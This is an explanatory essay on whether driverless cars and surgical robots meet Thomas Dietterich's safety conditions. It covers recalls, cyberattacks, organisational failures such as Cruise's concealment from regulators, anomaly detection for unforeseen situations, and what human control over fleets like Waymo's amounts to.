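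Other companies have had similar trouble. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 332 vehicles for crossing lane lines unnecessarily near junctions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). It recalled another 105 because their software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

These cars do not meet the condition Dietterich set in February 2015, that validation must ensure such problems do not arise. They come closer to meeting his condition from a month later, that a system should remain safe when its AI makes a mistake. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault and said that the sensors for avoiding people kept working while a car passed a bus. Luck may also have helped prevent collisions, because in one Austin incident a car set off while a student was crossing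 the street.

### Errors in the code instead of errors at the wheel

Cummings argues that driverless cars have moved human error instead of removing it. She points out that when NHTSA attributed 94% of crashes to drivers, a figure supporters of the technology often cite, it meant only that the driver's error was the last event in a chain that might also include poor lighting or bad road design. Without a driver, a programmer can make the error at the start of the chain, long before the crash. She considers such errors harder to deal with because they stay hidden until something triggers them.

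One of Cummings's examples is a crash in June 2022, when a Cruise robotaxi was turning left across traffic. It predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked in the middle of the junction and the car hit it, injuring people in both vehicles. Cummings wants governments to regulate driverless cars more strictly because she expects companies to cut corners otherwise, but she does not want to ban the cars.

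The main reply is that a company can correct an error in every car at once. Waymo installed its school-bus repair on 3,067 vehicles in 12 days. This is a real advantage over human drivers, because a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

But a software release can spread a fault just as fast as a repair. The release that caused the school-bus fault reached much of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault quickly, in October, but its cars were still passing buses months later. The reply to Cummings is therefore sound only if companies find faults early and repair them successfully. Her own argument is also limited, because it identifies where the errors come from but doesn't establish whether driverless cars crash more often than human drivers.

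### Cyberattacks on cars

In July 2015, six months after Dietterich and Horvitz published their warning, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee over the internet. The driver, a journalist from *Wired*, had agreed to the test and was on a motorway near St Louis. The researchers disabled the accelerator and later, off the motorway, the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software.

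The Jeep had a driver who could at least try to steer it to safety, but a robotaxi passenger has no controls. Robotaxis also need a data connection for software updates and remote assistance, and an attacker who got into the systems that manage a fleet might affect many cars at once.

Regulators in much of the world now require carmakers to protect vehicles against cyberattacks. Under UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024, a manufacturer must have a system for managing cyber risk throughout a vehicle's life. It must assess the threats to each type of vehicle, test its defences, watch for attacks after sale and report to the authorities at least once a year. It cannot sell a vehicle type without approval under the regulation. The United States, where most of the robotaxis run by Waymo, Tesla and Zoox operate, does not apply Regulation 155,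 and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance for cars is voluntary.

The best-known cases of 2025 involved companies' computer systems more than moving cars. In January, the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed a flaw in a Subaru web portal that had let them unlock, start and track cars remotely. Subaru had fixed it within a day of their report. From the end of August, a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, but the attackers did not take control of any cars on the road.

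No publicly known cyberattack has caused a robotaxi to crash. That is reassuring, but it does not meet Dietterich's condition that people should be confident the system would survive a large-scale attack. Regulation 155 gives some grounds for confidence because it requires companies to look for weaknesses, but they do not have to show that a whole fleet could stop safely during an attack.

### Cyberattacks on surgical robots

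In experiments published in 2015, Tamara Bonaci, Howard Chizeck and colleagues at the University of Washington tested attacks on the Raven II, a surgical robot used for research and not on patients. Volunteers moved small blocks with the robot by remote control while the researchers interfered with the connection. The researchers made the robot's movements jerky and hard to control, took control away from the operator, and triggered the emergency stop repeatedly so that nobody could use the robot.

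These results apply less to a da Vinci in an ordinary hospital. The Washington team was studying surgery over long distances and public networks, for example after a disaster, whereas a da Vinci surgeon usually sits in the same room as the patient and controls the robot through a cable. The risk grows if surgeons operate from another city.

American law is stricter on medical devices than on cars. Since 2023, manufacturers seeking FDA approval for a new device that runs software and can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. They must also be able to supply updates and must list the device's software components, so that hospitals can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The FDA can refuse an application that leaves these out. The law does not automatically cover older robots that hospitals already own, unless the manufacturer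 changes them enough to need a new approval.

No publicly known attack has injured a patient by taking over a surgical robot, but attacks on hospitals and their suppliers have done harm in other ways. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than a thousand operations and appointments. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a delayed blood test during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. An attack on a supplier could therefore prevent a hospital from performing surgery even if its robot is secure.

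### Can an organisation prevent accidents?

Dietterich's condition on organisations draws on a dispute among social scientists. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully predict, and failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them. Adding safety devices can make these systems more dangerous, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

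The researchers who studied high-reliability organisations were more hopeful. Dietterich takes from them five traits that such organisations share:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff report every mistake and study near misses. They treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People with different training examine the same event and challenge each other's explanations.
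- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always has a detailed picture of what is happening now.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise dealing with surprises.
- **Loose structure.** Anyone can raise an alarm and stop work, and news of a problem travels to whoever may understand it.

The history of aviation is evidence against Perrow's pessimism. According to *Robots Are Already Killing People*, on Schneier on Security, early air deaths led to regulation, and investigators now examine every airline crash closely, which leads to safer technology and procedures.

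Perrow's description fits a fleet of robotaxis better than a single one, which fits only loosely because its crash does not set off others. Cars in a fleet share software, remote staff and data connections. Cummings describes 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their remote centre and trapped another driver in a traffic jam. That was a nuisance, but the same kind of shared failure could be deadly if it blocked an ambulance.

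### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, as its safe fallback required, dragging the woman about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

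Cruise staff met the DMV, NHTSA and other officials the next day. They played or tried to play a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not tell the officials that the car had dragged her. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things.

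The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

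Cruise did badly on most of the five traits. Its staff quickly worked out in detail what had happened, but nobody made sure that the regulators knew too. Managers focused on a simpler account, that a human driver had caused the crash, which was true but incomplete. Many people knew about the dragging, and any of them should have been able to stop the meetings and correct the account. A high-reliability organisation would also have wanted outsiders to study the failure, because another company's cars might do the same thing. In May 2025 Zoox reported a related weakness to NHTSA, that a very slow-moving car might not detect a person lying right beside it (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025).

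Waymo's recent record is better, though uneven. Its staff found the first school-bus incident without a police citation to alert them, and its safety committee restricted motorway driving after incidents in April and May 2026. A company preoccupied with failure does these things. But such a company might also have stopped driving near Austin's school buses when the repair did not work, which Waymo refused to do.

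### Could a hospital meet the same standard?

Hospitals have adopted some of these habits. In many operating theatres, staff go through a checklist before the first incision, and a nurse can halt the operation if something is wrong. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once teams began using the World Health Organization's checklist. But in 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province had pressed them all to use checklists. One likely explanation is that some teams filled in the form without changing how they worked.

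Stephen Pettitt's death after robotic heart surgery in Newcastle in 2015 shows how an organisation can fail in its use of a teleoperated robot. The inquest heard that his surgeon had too little training on the robot, and that two experts who were there to guide the surgeon left before the operation ended. The surgeon directly controlled the instruments throughout, and better software would not have fixed the lack of training or the experts' early departure.

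A hospital's job is also harder in some respects than a robotaxi company's. Waymo can learn from data across its whole fleet, but a hospital may do only a few robotic operations of a given kind each month, so its staff see few near misses. The manufacturer deals with more hospitals but does not manage their staff. To meet Dietterich's stronger condition, hospitals would have to report near misses to each other and to the manufacturer, and a surgical department would have to stop using the robot whenever it lacked a trained team. Some departments could do this now for teleoperated surgery. For a robot operating by itself, they would also need staff with enough regular practice to recognise its errors and finish the operation by hand.

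## Situations the designers did not foresee

A machine might meet something nobody had planned for even if the company validated its software, kept attackers out and studied every near miss. Dietterich cared most about this risk, and he said in his presidential address, printed in 2017, that it would remain even if engineers dealt with all the others he had listed.

An engineer who hears about a potato in a car's tailpipe can add a check for it, but the model still leaves out a rag, a wasps' nest and whatever else could block the tailpipe.

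### Known and unknown unknowns

Suppose a driverless car approaches a crossing where a man is standing at the kerb. Whether he will step out is a known unknown. The designers expected pedestrians, so the software can estimate the probability that he will, perhaps 20%, and slow the car. Further on, a roll of carpet has fallen off a van and is unwinding across the lane. If the designers never represented anything like it in the software, the carpet is an unknown unknown, so the software has no probability to assign and may label it as road.

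Surgery also involves both known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A robot may not have the exact depth of an artery under a layer of fat, but its designers can give it a range of likely depths and keep the blade clear of all of them. A metal clip left behind in an earlier operation is an unknown unknown if the robot's model includes only tissue and its own instruments.

The usual way of training a classifier makes unknown unknowns worse. Dietterich's group at Oregon State trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. This training assigns every possible image to one of the 54 groups, so the program had to label even a leaf or a twig as an insect. The researchers hoped it would do so with low confidence. But when they set it to reject low-confidence images, it rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and still accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

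### Scoring how strange an input is

Dietterich's group then put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector gives each input a score, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the input and raises an alarm. Otherwise the classifier labels it. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reports Dietterich's view that an alarm should trigger a safety action chosen in advance. A car, for example, might slow down and pull off the road.

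The group tested this on printed letters. They trained an isolation forest, a type of anomaly detector, on only A and B, then showed it the whole alphabet. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random until each example is separated from the rest. An odd example usually takes fewer splits to separate, so it gets a higher score. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, the group had to tolerate false alarms on 50% of the As and Bs.

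Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the detector would have missed more new letters. Every detector of this kind has this trade-off, and only a better detector can reduce both errors at once.

### What the 2018 guarantee assumes

Engineers can easily set a threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms, because they have plenty of familiar objects to test it on. Setting one for a chosen rate of misses is harder, because nobody has a collection of the objects nobody has thought of. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for doing this, developed by Dietterich's group. The method uses a collection containing only familiar categories and an unlabelled mixture in which a known share of the objects is new. For a car, the mixture might come from cameras on ordinary roads.

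Suppose the mixture has 1,000 objects and 100 of them are new, though nobody knows which. At a certain threshold, 90% of the clean objects score too low to raise an alarm, so about 810 of the 900 familiar objects in the mixture should do so as well. If 820 objects in the mixture score that low, the extra 10 must be new. This threshold would therefore miss 10 of the 100 new objects. In general, if F(x) is the share of objects that score x or less, and α is the share of the mixture that is new, then

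F_new(x) = [F_mixture(x) − (1 − α) × F_clean(x)] ÷ α.

The method calculates this for every possible threshold and picks the highest one that misses no more than the permitted share. This keeps false alarms as low as possible.

With limited data these shares are only estimates, so Liu and colleagues calculated how many examples, n, each collection needs:

n > ½ ln[2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1 ÷ ε)² × [(2 − α) ÷ α]²

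Here ε is an allowance for estimation error and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose engineers set a target miss rate of 5% for new objects and set ε and δ at 5% each. They can then be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of new objects. This requires about 315,000 examples in each collection if 10% of the mixture is new, and about 35 million if 1% is new. The formula is conservative, and in tests on artificial data the method generally reached its target with 10,000 examples or fewer when new objects were common.

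The guarantee also assumes that engineers know the share of new objects, or at least an upper limit on it, which may not be true on roads. In his slides *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2021) said that data alone cannot generally reveal this share. Under reasonable assumptions his group could find a reliable lower limit, but the guarantee needs an upper one. Overestimating the share is safe but causes more false alarms, which rose by between 1 and 34 percentage points when the group overstated the share by up to one point.

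The method also assumes that the new objects a car meets are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the mixture. It gives no guarantee about a type of scooter that goes on sale next year, or about an object an attacker designs to fool the detector. Liu and colleagues say that their approach makes no sense against an adversary.

It also does not limit false alarms, which ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets and were higher on two sets of images.

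### How often would a car stop for nothing?

Suppose a robotaxi scores ten objects a minute, or 150 on a 15-minute ride, and pulls over at every alarm. The table applies these assumptions to 500,000 rides a week, about as many as Waymo gives.

| False alarm rate | Needless stops per hour of driving | Needless stops per week, all rides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the letter test) | 300 | 37.5 million |
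| 3.6% (the best 2018 result) | about 22 | 2.7 million |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 75,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.006 | 750 |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, far better than either early result, would interrupt about one ride in seven. If one object in 10,000 is new and the detector catches 95% of them, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Engineers will be tempted to raise the detector's threshold, but the car would then miss more of the new objects.

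Dietterich noted that an unforeseen situation is easier to detect if the system can wait and compare a batch of recent inputs with the previous batch. But a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 13 metres in each second it waits. The car could also respond in stages, slowing at a weak alarm and stopping only at a strong one, so that most false alarms would delay it by a few seconds instead of bringing it to a halt at the kerb.

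### Planning for the worst tenth

Dietterich also described a way to make plans more cautious. A planner usually chooses the action with the best average result, even though that action can carry a small chance of disaster. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of only the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. A planner that maximises CVaR gives up some good results to make the bad ones less bad. In Dietterich's illustration, this change raised the average of the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94, where higher is better, but made the best outcomes significantly worse.

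A car is waiting to turn across traffic. Its planner considers ten equally likely outcomes for each choice and scores them from 0 to 10. If the car goes now, nine outcomes score 7 and one, a near collision, scores 1. If it waits, nine score 5 and one scores 4. Going now has the better average, 6.4 against 4.9, but the cautious planner waits because it compares CVaR, which here is the score of the worst outcome, and waiting scores 4 against 1.

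This caution also protects against some errors in the model. Suppose any outcome might be up to ten times as likely as the planner calculated. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the worst error of this size makes it certain that the outcome falls in the worst tenth. The true average would then be 1 for going and 4 for waiting, the same as the CVaR figures. A planner that maximises the average of the worst tenth therefore also chooses the plan that does best under the worst tenfold error. Yinlam Chow and colleagues proved in 2015 that this holds for plans with many steps, if the errors along any one path multiply to no more than ten. To protect against a larger error, up to a factor of η, the planner maximises the average of the worst 1/η of outcomes.

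Driving needs a very large η. If a serious crash happens on one trip in a million, trips with such crashes make up only one in 100,000 of the worst tenth of trips and may hardly affect the plan. The engineers could look at the worst millionth instead, but they would then depend on the model's estimates of extremely rare events, for which it has the least data.

CVaR also cannot deal with unknown unknowns. An outcome missing from the model has a probability of zero in the calculation, and multiplying that by ten leaves it at zero. Dietterich accordingly listed the method under known unknowns. It could keep a surgical robot's blade further from an artery of uncertain depth, but it would not help the robot avoid a clip that is missing from the model.

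### Recent results on the road

Detectors for driving have improved a great deal since the letter test. Researchers now usually test how well a detector marks the pixels in a camera image that belong to an unfamiliar object. They set its threshold to catch 95% of those pixels, then count the normal pixels it marks by mistake.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compared methods for detecting unfamiliar objects in two sets of road photographs. The first set has 31 different obstacles, some of them at night or in snow. The best method on this set wrongly marked 0.08% of normal pixels as unfamiliar. The same method wrongly marked 22.57% on the second set, whose streets look more like the training images. Another method varied less, with error rates of 0.10% and 1.45%. Relying on the classifier's own confidence gave 16.6% and 33.2%.

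These rates do not fit into the table of needless stops, because a car would react to a cluster of marked pixels, not a single one. They are still evidence of progress, though the tests are easier than a street in several ways. The tests score only the road area and ignore any marked patch smaller than 50 pixels, although a small patch may be a distant piece of debris. For some scores, researchers also choose the threshold using pictures in which the obstacles are already labelled. Shoeb and colleagues point out that a company rarely has many such labels for the objects its cars will meet.

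In several of the best methods for detecting unfamiliar objects, engineers paste everyday objects into street scenes and train the software to treat them as strange. This works well, but Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object is still unknown once the software has trained on it. In their experiments, this training also made the software slightly worse at recognising ordinary things.

### Recent results in surgical video

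Surgical detectors are further behind. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a program to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder operations from one hospital. They then tested how well 24 detectors could flag images from other operations with unfamiliar instruments. Their main score is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Seventeen detectors scored below 60%, and nine of those did worse than guessing.

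The program's average confidence was 79% when it recognised a grasper, a tool for holding tissue, in the familiar videos, but its confidence was 94% when it wrongly called unfamiliar robotic instruments graspers. A robot that handed over control only when its confidence fell would have continued operating despite this mistake.

One detector did much better, scoring 97%, but Gutbrod and colleagues had tuned it on samples from the same outside collections, so the test images weren't entirely new to it. They also found that it relied heavily on differences in how images looked, such as those between two cameras. When the only change was smoke from burnt tissue, it scored 65%.

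Another approach is to train a program to reconstruct video of normal surgery and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. *Surgical Scene Understanding in the Era of Foundation AI Models* (2025) recommends this where labelled examples are scarce. The same review shows how bubbles, fog, blur and instruments blocking the view make surgical images hard to read. These are common in normal operations, so a detector that raises an alarm for them will constantly interrupt the surgeon.

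Detectors must also work while a robot is moving. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), several copies of a program learn to insert a needle in a simulator, and strong disagreement among them counts as a warning. In one test the needle dropped at step 8, but the warning came at step 30, probably because the robot's arm or the practice tissue often hides the needle. A badly placed camera, which changes the whole picture, set off the warning throughout.

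Robot arms outside surgery have similar trouble. *RoboVAD* (2026) tested how well systems detect failures in videos of robot arms doing jobs such as stacking cubes. When both the job and the type of failure were new, the best system scored 67.4% on the measure that pools all the video frames, where guessing would again score 50%.

### After the alarm

A detector is only useful if the machine can do something safe when the alarm goes off. Dietterich told Kumar that no action is safe everywhere but that, as a rule, "removing energy from the system is a good idea". For a car this means braking. Most of the danger in a moving car comes from its speed, so slowing down reduces the harm whatever the strange object is, and the software can avoid driving into the carpet without identifying it.

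Braking is not always the safe response. Dietterich gave the example of snow on an icy day, when a sudden stop may cause a rear-end crash. Stopped cars can also block a street, as Waymos did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Other fallbacks can fail too. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in 2023 was pulling over as a safety measure, but its software had misread the situation. A car may also detect a hazard and not respond strongly enough. Waymo recalled cars that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop. Even so, a company can design a few fallbacks that suit most surprises on most streets.

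Suppose a fully autonomous robot is removing a gallbladder and cuts a small artery that was missing from its model. Blood covers the camera's view, the anomaly score jumps and the alarm correctly goes off. If the robot stops, the patient keeps bleeding, because the pressure comes from the patient's heart, which the robot cannot shut off. If it withdraws its instruments, it may also release tissue that they were pressing shut.

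To make the patient safe, the robot would have to find the source of the bleeding and close it without damaging the nearby bile duct. That takes more skill than the cut that caused the bleeding, and the robot would have to do it just after an alarm showed that its model no longer fits what its camera sees. In slides from 2021, now five years old, Dietterich graded AI on the abilities of a high-reliability organisation, giving it a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. A robot facing a bleed needs all three abilities, whereas a car can often manage by detecting the anomaly alone.

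Detection helps in surgery when the alarm comes early enough. A robot that notices an unfamiliar clip before cutting can usually hold still while a surgeon looks. Empleo and colleagues' system hands control back to the surgeon after a warning. They also added a boundary around the wound that the needle may not cross, to keep the robot from tearing the tissue even if the detector misses the problem. However, they checked the boundary only on a recorded movement, and it guards against a danger they had foreseen. For other dangers, the system depends on a surgeon who is ready to take over.

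### Do large models solve the problem?

An unknown unknown is unknown only to a particular model. The insect program had 54 categories, but engineers now train large models on hundreds of millions of pictures and captions, including ones of carpets, ostriches and carnival floats. On this view, Dietterich was describing a weakness of small models that wider training will mostly remove. He had already partly agreed. One proposal in his address was to expand the model, because existing systems failed mainly through having "a model of almost nothing".

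Some evidence for this comes from driving. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) added two steps to an existing detector. The first looks for gaps in the area the software has marked as road. The second uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text, to compare each gap with descriptions of 19 ordinary things, such as cars and traffic lights. If nothing matches well, the system treats the gap as an unknown object. The table gives the share of normal pixels wrongly marked as unfamiliar, again with the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

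| Set of road images | Original detector | With the two added steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 35.7% | 11.2% |
| SMIYC-Obstacle | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| RoadAnomaly | 28.9% | 28.9% |

The gains on the first two sets are large, although they are partly due to the road step. On RoadAnomaly, which includes animals, rocks and debris, the added steps made no difference, and a rival method trained on stand-in objects reached 6.9%. CLIP dates from 2021 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what a current model could recognise. However, a car needs the answer within a fraction of a second from an onboard computer. In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues thought even models of about 200 million parameters were too computationally demanding for that.

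In medicine the case is weaker because the training data are narrower. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested two models trained on medical images and text. With their method, one model separated familiar from unfamiliar brain scans perfectly or almost perfectly. The same model scored 54.6%, close to guessing, on microscope slides where the unfamiliar ones differed only slightly from the familiar. They left out surgical video because neither model had trained on any, so their predictions on it were unreliable. Hospitals could collect more video, but it would rarely include serious surprises, and each recording would show only how one surgeon responded.

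Wider training also makes the remaining surprises harder to measure. If it cuts the share of new objects from 1% to 0.1%, the 2018 formula requires about a hundred times as many examples for the same guarantee, roughly 3.5 billion in each collection. Test miles are already a slow way to measure fatal crashes, and they provide even less evidence about an object that a fleet meets once in ten years. The cars would still be safer, because they would meet fewer things they could not recognise. Liu and colleagues accept that a lower detection rate may be tolerable when new objects are rare, except in uses where a single missed object is a serious threat.

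Recognising an object also does not determine how to respond to it. Shoeb and colleagues point out that avoiding an animal takes a different manoeuvre from avoiding lost cargo, because the animal may move. The objection is therefore strongest for cars, which can often slow down and keep well away from anything doubtful, whereas a surgical robot that correctly identified a torn artery would still have to repair it.

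## Whether full autonomy means that nobody is in control

Dietterich claimed in September 2015, at a conference held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that nobody should ever build a fully autonomous system. His reason does not depend on how well the system works, so his objection would apply even if a machine one day met all of his conditions for deployment.

### The argument step by step

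FedScoop quotes the argument in three sentences, which come to this:

1. A fully autonomous system is, by definition, one that people do not control.
2. People should never be in a situation where they lack control.
3. So people should never create a fully autonomous system.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is a definition, so neither more test miles nor a lower crash rate could weaken it. The argument is therefore much stronger than Dietterich's 2017 judgement that the technology was "not yet sufficiently robust", which implies that the technology might become robust enough.

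Dietterich said the danger lay more in autonomy than in intelligence. He distinguished tools such as Siri, which he thought were already smarter than people in some ways, from systems that act by themselves. FedScoop gave high-speed trading and Google's self-driving cars, the project that became Waymo, as examples of autonomous systems, so the argument was at least partly about cars.

His alternative was to build "a human-and-machine system". He was adding to a remark by Hadas Kress-Gazit, a Cornell professor, who had imagined a car telling its driver to take over because snow was degrading its sensors. That car would be Level 3 and would depend on the kind of sudden handover Dietterich and Horvitz warned about a month later. The humans in the system could also be a robotaxi company's engineers, remote staff and managers, though whether they count as being in control depends on what "control"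 means.

### Four kinds of control

People have direct control of a machine when they make each movement or can correct it as it happens. They have supervisory control when they watch the machine and are expected to step in. A third kind of control is the power to stop the machine, which someone can have without watching it. The slowest kind is deciding how the machine is designed to behave, where it may run and whether to withdraw it from service.

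| | Da Vinci | Bone-milling robot | Robotaxi | Robot operating with no surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Yes | Not while it cuts | No | No |
| Supervision | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Power to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but stopping may harm the patient |
| Design and limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody steers a moving Waymo, and according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff do not continuously monitor any car. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

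People can still stop the cars. A passenger can press a button to make a Waymo pull over, and the company can order its whole fleet in a city to park. Regulators can also restrict the conditions in which the cars may operate. California's ban on driverless Waymos on motorways took effect on 11 November 2026, five days after the last of the incidents that prompted it. It will stay until the company shows that it has fixed the fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Regulatory control is slow and can also fail, as it did when an earlier restriction did not prevent the November incidents.

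Dietterich's argument rules out robotaxis only if "control" changes meaning between its two premises. If the word means direct control or supervision, the first premise is true of a robotaxi, but the second becomes the claim that people should never let a machine act unwatched, which needs its own argument. If the word covers all four kinds of control, the second premise is hard to dispute, since hardly anyone wants a machine that nobody can stop, limit or withdraw. But the first premise is then false of a robotaxi, so the conclusion does not apply to it.

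A defender of Dietterich could reply that the power to stop or withdraw a system comes too late. If a robotaxi misjudges a cyclist, nobody can prevent the collision in the next second, and a ban the following week does not help the cyclist. That is true, and it is a good reason to want supervision if supervision works. But we need evidence, rather than a definition of full autonomy, to know how much it matters, because that depends on how often robotaxis make such mistakes and how often a human would have prevented them.

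### How remote assistance works

Remote staff come closest to controlling a robotaxi during a trip. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they used such staff. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writing that its staff can only give information and advice, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

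Waymo gave a fuller account in its letter, which Markey's office published with Interiano's. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a pool of remote workers, and software assigns it to someone certified for that type of problem. The worker answers a question or suggests a path, then returns to the pool. The car usually gets its answer within seconds. It stays in control of the driving while it waits and resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. It can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

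Waymo does not intend remote assistance to prevent collisions. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and about 250 if the centre is abroad. The worker then still has to look at the scene and respond. Remote staff are more useful after a collision. When a Waymo hit a student who was on foot in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

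Tesla gives its staff more power. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, and as a last resort they can take over a car moving at no more than 2 miles an hour and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February it had used the tool only in training. Staff at both companies therefore have a little direct control, but only over cars that are stopped or nearly stopped.

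None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help their cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo told Markey that the figure was a trade secret and would not help anyone judge how well its system drives. The second claim is partly right, since a car may request help it does not need. But without the figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether staff make one decision in a thousand trips or several on every trip.

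The companies disclosed some of their delays, with one-way averages ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but neither researchers nor the federal government has set a limit on delays for remote advice. Waymo was the only company with staff abroad. About half its remote workers are in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. After receiving the replies, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

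Companies distinguish sharply between advising a car and controlling it, but sometimes the advice decides what the car does. In Austin in January 2026, a remote worker in Michigan gave a Waymo a wrong answer that sent it past a stopped school bus, though the worker never touched the brakes. Markey's office cites the case against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. But when it asks a question because it is unsure what its sensors show, it has much less to check the answer against.

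### What happened when San Francisco lost power

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in already congested streets.

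More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and police or firefighters had to move at least two. Waymos delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

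If 1,500 cars request help at the same moment, 70 people are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about 11 minutes, which explains the backlog. That car may then reach another dark traffic light at the next junction. The cars also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

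Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software, according to IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*. Waymo had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not adjusted them to the size of its fleet. In Dietterich's terms, Waymo had built a human-and-machine system whose human part was too small.

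Waymo did suspend its service, ordering the cars to pull over and park and bringing them back to its depots in waves. But stopping the cars was a poor remedy when many had already stopped in the wrong places. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, and a company cannot send orders to a car that has lost its connection. Waymo says that such a car can still find a place to park. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

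Robotaxis can stall at the same time even without a power cut. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 of them in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026).

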